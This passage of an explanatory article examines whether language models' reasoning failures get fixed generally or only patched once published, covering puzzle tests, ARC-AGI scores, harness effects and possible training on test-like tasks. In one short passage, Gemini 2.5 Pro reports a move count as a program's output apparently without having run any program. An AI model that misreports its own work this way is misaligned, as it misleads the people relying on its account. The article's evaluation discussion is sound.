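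The models got better at judging whether the usual formula was valid when the researchers rewarded that judgement directly. In one setup, the model earned an extra quarter of a point for stating this correctly. Compared with rewarding answers alone, this raised H − F on mechanisms absent from training by 25 points for Qwen3-8B and 55 points for Qwen3.5-9B. This is the study's best evidence that models can learn a habit of checking that carries over to new cases, although all the cases involve physics formulas in the same kind of template.

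The models gave better verdicts but may not have acted on them. DeepSeek V4 Flash had earlier called a formula invalid and still used it. The researchers had also required accuracy to stay within 3 points of the answer-reward models' accuracy. Neither model in the planned comparison met that requirement, so the researchers don't count the test as passed.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports a similar pattern with unanswerable problems. Ordinary rewards made models decline these problems less often, and direct rewards for declining reversed this. But the direct rewards had little effect on the smallest of the four models, which has 1.5 billion parameters. After this training, it declined only 4% of the unanswerable maths problems written by people, while the three larger models declined about 80%.

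## What happened to published failures as models advanced

Ran and colleagues could say what had fixed a failure because they did the training themselves. When a new commercial model solves a problem that older models got wrong, outsiders rarely know why. Its developer may have trained it on that exact problem or on a wider range of problems. The model may also reason for longer or write a program to do the work. Any of these can fix a published failure, but not all of them help with unpublished ones.

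### The sliding puzzle

In Sotala's sliding puzzle, a piece can move into an empty square beside, above or below it, and the task is to reach the target in as few moves as possible.

| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

Sun has to go one row down and one column across, so it needs at least two moves. Snake and Star also need at least two each, while Leaf, Bell and Flower need at least three each:

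2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15

Each move shifts one piece by one square, so no solution can be shorter than 15 moves. A commenter found a 15-move solution: Bell down, Snake left, Flower right, Star up, Flower up, Bell right twice, Leaf down twice, Leaf left, Sun right, Sun down, Star left, Flower up, Snake up.

GPT-4.5 had claimed that the minimum was 30 moves, but no legal solution has 30 moves. Every legal move changes the total distance by exactly one, so getting from 15 to 0 takes an odd number of moves.

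In Sotala's own tests, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a piece diagonally at some point. Commenters on *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* soon reported better results with other models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 each wrote a program that checks every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on until it finds the target. On the day o4-mini came out, its high-effort version answered 15 and listed valid moves when asked. The commenter who reported this suspected that it had also run a program. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same search in detail, then gave 23 moves as a program's result, apparently without having run one.

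Training on the post can't explain these successes, because o1 was already out when Sotala published it and o4-mini followed within days. The successes are evidence of progress, because o1 and o3 chose a suitable algorithm unprompted, while Claude had needed a hint. But a program then kept track of the pieces, so we can't tell whether these models had become better at tracking them on their own.

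### The eight-puzzle without a program

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 random eight-puzzles and didn't let them run code. An eight-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one empty square. Any legal solution counted, however long.

GPT-5 with reasoning did best, solving 30% of the puzzles when the prompt included worked examples of a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle across three prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Those two models failed mostly by making illegal moves, the same mistake Sotala had seen.

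The researchers then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last legal position. When they also told GPT-5 what had gone wrong and how long the shortest solution was, its success rate rose to 68%. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

In a final test, Schepanowski and Ling asked for one move at a time, giving each model only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. The model couldn't look up which positions it had already visited, or continue a plan from an earlier reply. No model solved anything, and GPT-5 returned to an earlier position in every run. The researchers take this as evidence of poor planning, but a person with the same limits might also repeat positions.

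The eight-puzzle is also harder than Sotala's puzzle, because having only one empty square often forces you to move a tile away from where it belongs. People lose track too. The commenter who found the 15-move solution worked only in typed text, without drawing or copying anything, and had to correct several mistakes. Still, the study shows that in late 2025 a leading model often couldn't keep track of a small board, even though models with a code tool had been solving Sotala's puzzle for months.

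### The rest of the list

Results on Sotala's other examples are more mixed. He had quoted someone who repeatedly beat o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same trap. Commenters found that o3-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro played well. Later, GPT-5 still lost in the usual way, while its reasoning version blocked the trap and won. This suggests reasoning made the difference, though the comparison covers very few games.

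One commenter reported that newer models did worse at chess, with o4-mini-high checkmated within six moves and o3 after 16, while the older GPT-4o played 24 fairly good moves before it started inventing piece positions.

New failures similar to the old ones also appeared. Sotala had complained that models broke simple rules when coaching someone. Another comment describes asking Claude Opus 4 whether a coach's messages stayed within a ten-sentence limit. Claude repeatedly reported that messages with fewer than ten sentences broke the limit. Sotala predicted this kind of failure, but anecdotes can't show whether such failures are becoming rarer.

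Unpublished tests would be more useful. Sotala quotes someone who had written ten logic puzzles about two years earlier, of which DeepSeek solved two and o3-mini-high three. If the puzzles were never published and later models solved most of them, patching would be an unlikely explanation. One commenter argued that models' mistakes are becoming more alike, so failures like these should disappear together. If models stopped failing the unpublished tests at the same time as the published ones, that would point to a broader cause than patching.

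### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series provides a more systematic record. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two more. In all three, people and models have to work out rules they haven't seen before, and the tasks don't require language or specialist knowledge.

In ARC-AGI-1, you see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In a simple invented example, the rule is to keep the largest shape and delete the rest. People take about 30 seconds per task. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks combine several rules or give shapes a meaning. For example, the number of holes in a shape might determine its new colour, which might then determine where the shape moves.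 These tasks take people about five minutes each.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or, in some games, click on a square. In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips or pours paint, and the player has to recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or that the pattern is the goal.

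As the foundation explains in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a completed level earns

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a limit slightly above 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the level is worth only 1%. In practice the testers stop a model at five times the human number, so even a slow success earns about 4%. A total below 1% therefore means that the model failed most levels, not just that it was slow.

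The paper also reports that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so a typical person may well fail some games.

Models did badly on each new version of ARC-AGI even after doing well on the previous one. An early and very expensive version of o3 had solved about 75% of ARC-AGI-1, but o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

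When ARC-AGI-3 was released, no model scored above 0.50% on it. Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%.

### New games mistaken for old ones

Before scores on ARC-AGI-3 began to rise, ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) describes three common kinds of failure, one of which looks a lot like mistaking a new problem for a familiar one.

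The models kept mistaking new games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and scored zero. Models mistook other games for Tetris, Sokoban, Pong or Frogger. According to ARC Prize, the model formed a theory of the whole game from a small visual resemblance and wasted its actions testing that theory. This is close to Ruthenis's account of templates.

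But the designers had tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, so these weren't familiar games with one detail changed. Mentioning Tetris also doesn't prove that Tetris caused the wrong move. In ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly named the mirror effect the game depends on, but instead of using it, went on considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. It may have turned to known games because it couldn't settle on a plan.

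A more common failure was to see what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never used the two keys together to turn the container the right way and then paint the pattern.

Models also won levels while getting the rules wrong, so a win did not show that a model had understood the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things. Opus turned its mistaken rule into a new one, that clicking on a target fills it, and never recovered.

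The analysis doesn't include how often each failure occurred. AI coding assistants did the initial sorting, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a special mode that prompted it to describe its interpretation of the game. That prompt may itself have led to more comparisons between the unfamiliar game and known ones.

In the runs described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra worked differently. It kept compact notes on its position, what it was carrying, which way it was facing and what it planned to do next. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with guards, including one that compared its predictions with what happened. This tests whether its theory fits the current game, much like the checking that Sotala thought models could learn to do. But these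 are only a few selected examples, and they don't show how often Astra still mistakes one game for another.

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, and some reports gave only the higher one. The scores differ because they were obtained with different harnesses, the software around a model that determines what it sees and remembers.

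With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. These are the scores in percent for each setting of Astra's reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
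| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The rise from 62.7% to 99.9% therefore comes from giving one model better memory, not from progress over time. The technology news site TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

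The table also shows that Astra solved nearly all of the games when its earlier reasoning was preserved, so most of its failures with the standard harness weren't due to an inability to work them out. Preserving earlier reasoning might have helped older models too, so their low scores may partly reflect poor note-taking.

A harness can also contain a lot of human problem-solving. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, which, according to TNW, uses documented features available to any developer.

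With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. It acknowledges that it was wrong, but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### Training on something like the test

The foundation has always kept its official test tasks private so that models can't memorise the answers. But on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the public practice tasks were very similar to the private ones. A developer could have a model invent and solve more tasks like these, then train it on the solutions that passed an automatic check. After millions of rounds, few private tasks would differ much from ones the model had trained on.

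The *ARC-AGI-3* paper states that the foundation believes this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is a line in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC tasks use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but much weaker evidence that the material explains the score. The tasks have been online since 2019, so a model could have learned the colour code without any special training. Nezhurina and colleagues had a better test for their Alice problem because they could compare the published version with an unpublished one.

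For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the 25 public games easier than the 110 private ones and deliberately different from them, so practising on the public games should help less on the private ones. Half of the private games are "semi-private", because the testers have to send them to the companies' servers, with a small risk of a leak. The scores given here all come from that half. If Astra scored similarly on the other half, which the foundation guards more closely, that would largely rule out a leak.

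### Is the gap closing?

Sotala's account would explain this record as the same gap showing up in each new test until training covers that test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, as you would expect if it had learned one kind of task very well and little that carried over to the next.

A more optimistic explanation is that models are improving faster at unfamiliar problems in general. They did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. They reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months after its release, and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months.

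The shrinking times are weaker evidence than they seem. The foundation released three preview games in July 2025, so developers had known the format of ARC-AGI-3 for more than a year when Astra came out. Developers may also have become faster at producing practice tasks for each new test, which would shorten the times even if general ability had not improved.

Low scores at release are ambiguous too. The foundation designs each version to measure what people can do and current models can't, so scores on a new version will start near zero even if models are improving overall. The altered puzzles had a similar problem, because their writers kept the edits that models got wrong.

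Astra's result is the hardest to explain by narrow training, because the private games have different mechanics from the public ones and no instructions. Astra might have practised on many other games and learned general ways of exploring them, such as trying each key and watching what changes. That would still be transfer to new rules, which is much more useful than a fix for one puzzle. But these methods may not help with familiar-answer errors, because they rely on feedback. A model with the wrong theory of a game often sees its next action fail, while a model that tells someone to walk to the car wash gets no sign that it made a mistake.

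Running older and newer models on a new type of task the day it becomes public is one way to separate the two explanations. On a kind of game that neither developer could have prepared for, Astra should beat Claude Opus 4.6 by a wide margin if its ability is general, and by a much smaller one if it learned mainly to play games like those in ARC-AGI-3. This comparison works even if the designers chose tasks that are hard for current models, as long as they didn't choose them by testing either of the two models.

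Researchers could also write several types of task now, seal them, and open one each year. If models scored higher on each new type the day it was opened, that would be evidence of general progress. If scores on each new type started just as low as on the last and improved only after publication, that would support Sotala's view. Writing all the tasks in advance would keep the researchers from being tempted to make each year's harder.

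Developers could help by disclosing whether they trained on ARC tasks or imitations of them, how many they used, and when they started. Outsiders would still have to guess how much this training contributed to a model's score. The most direct test, which only the developer can run, would be to train a second copy of the model without those tasks and compare the two scores.
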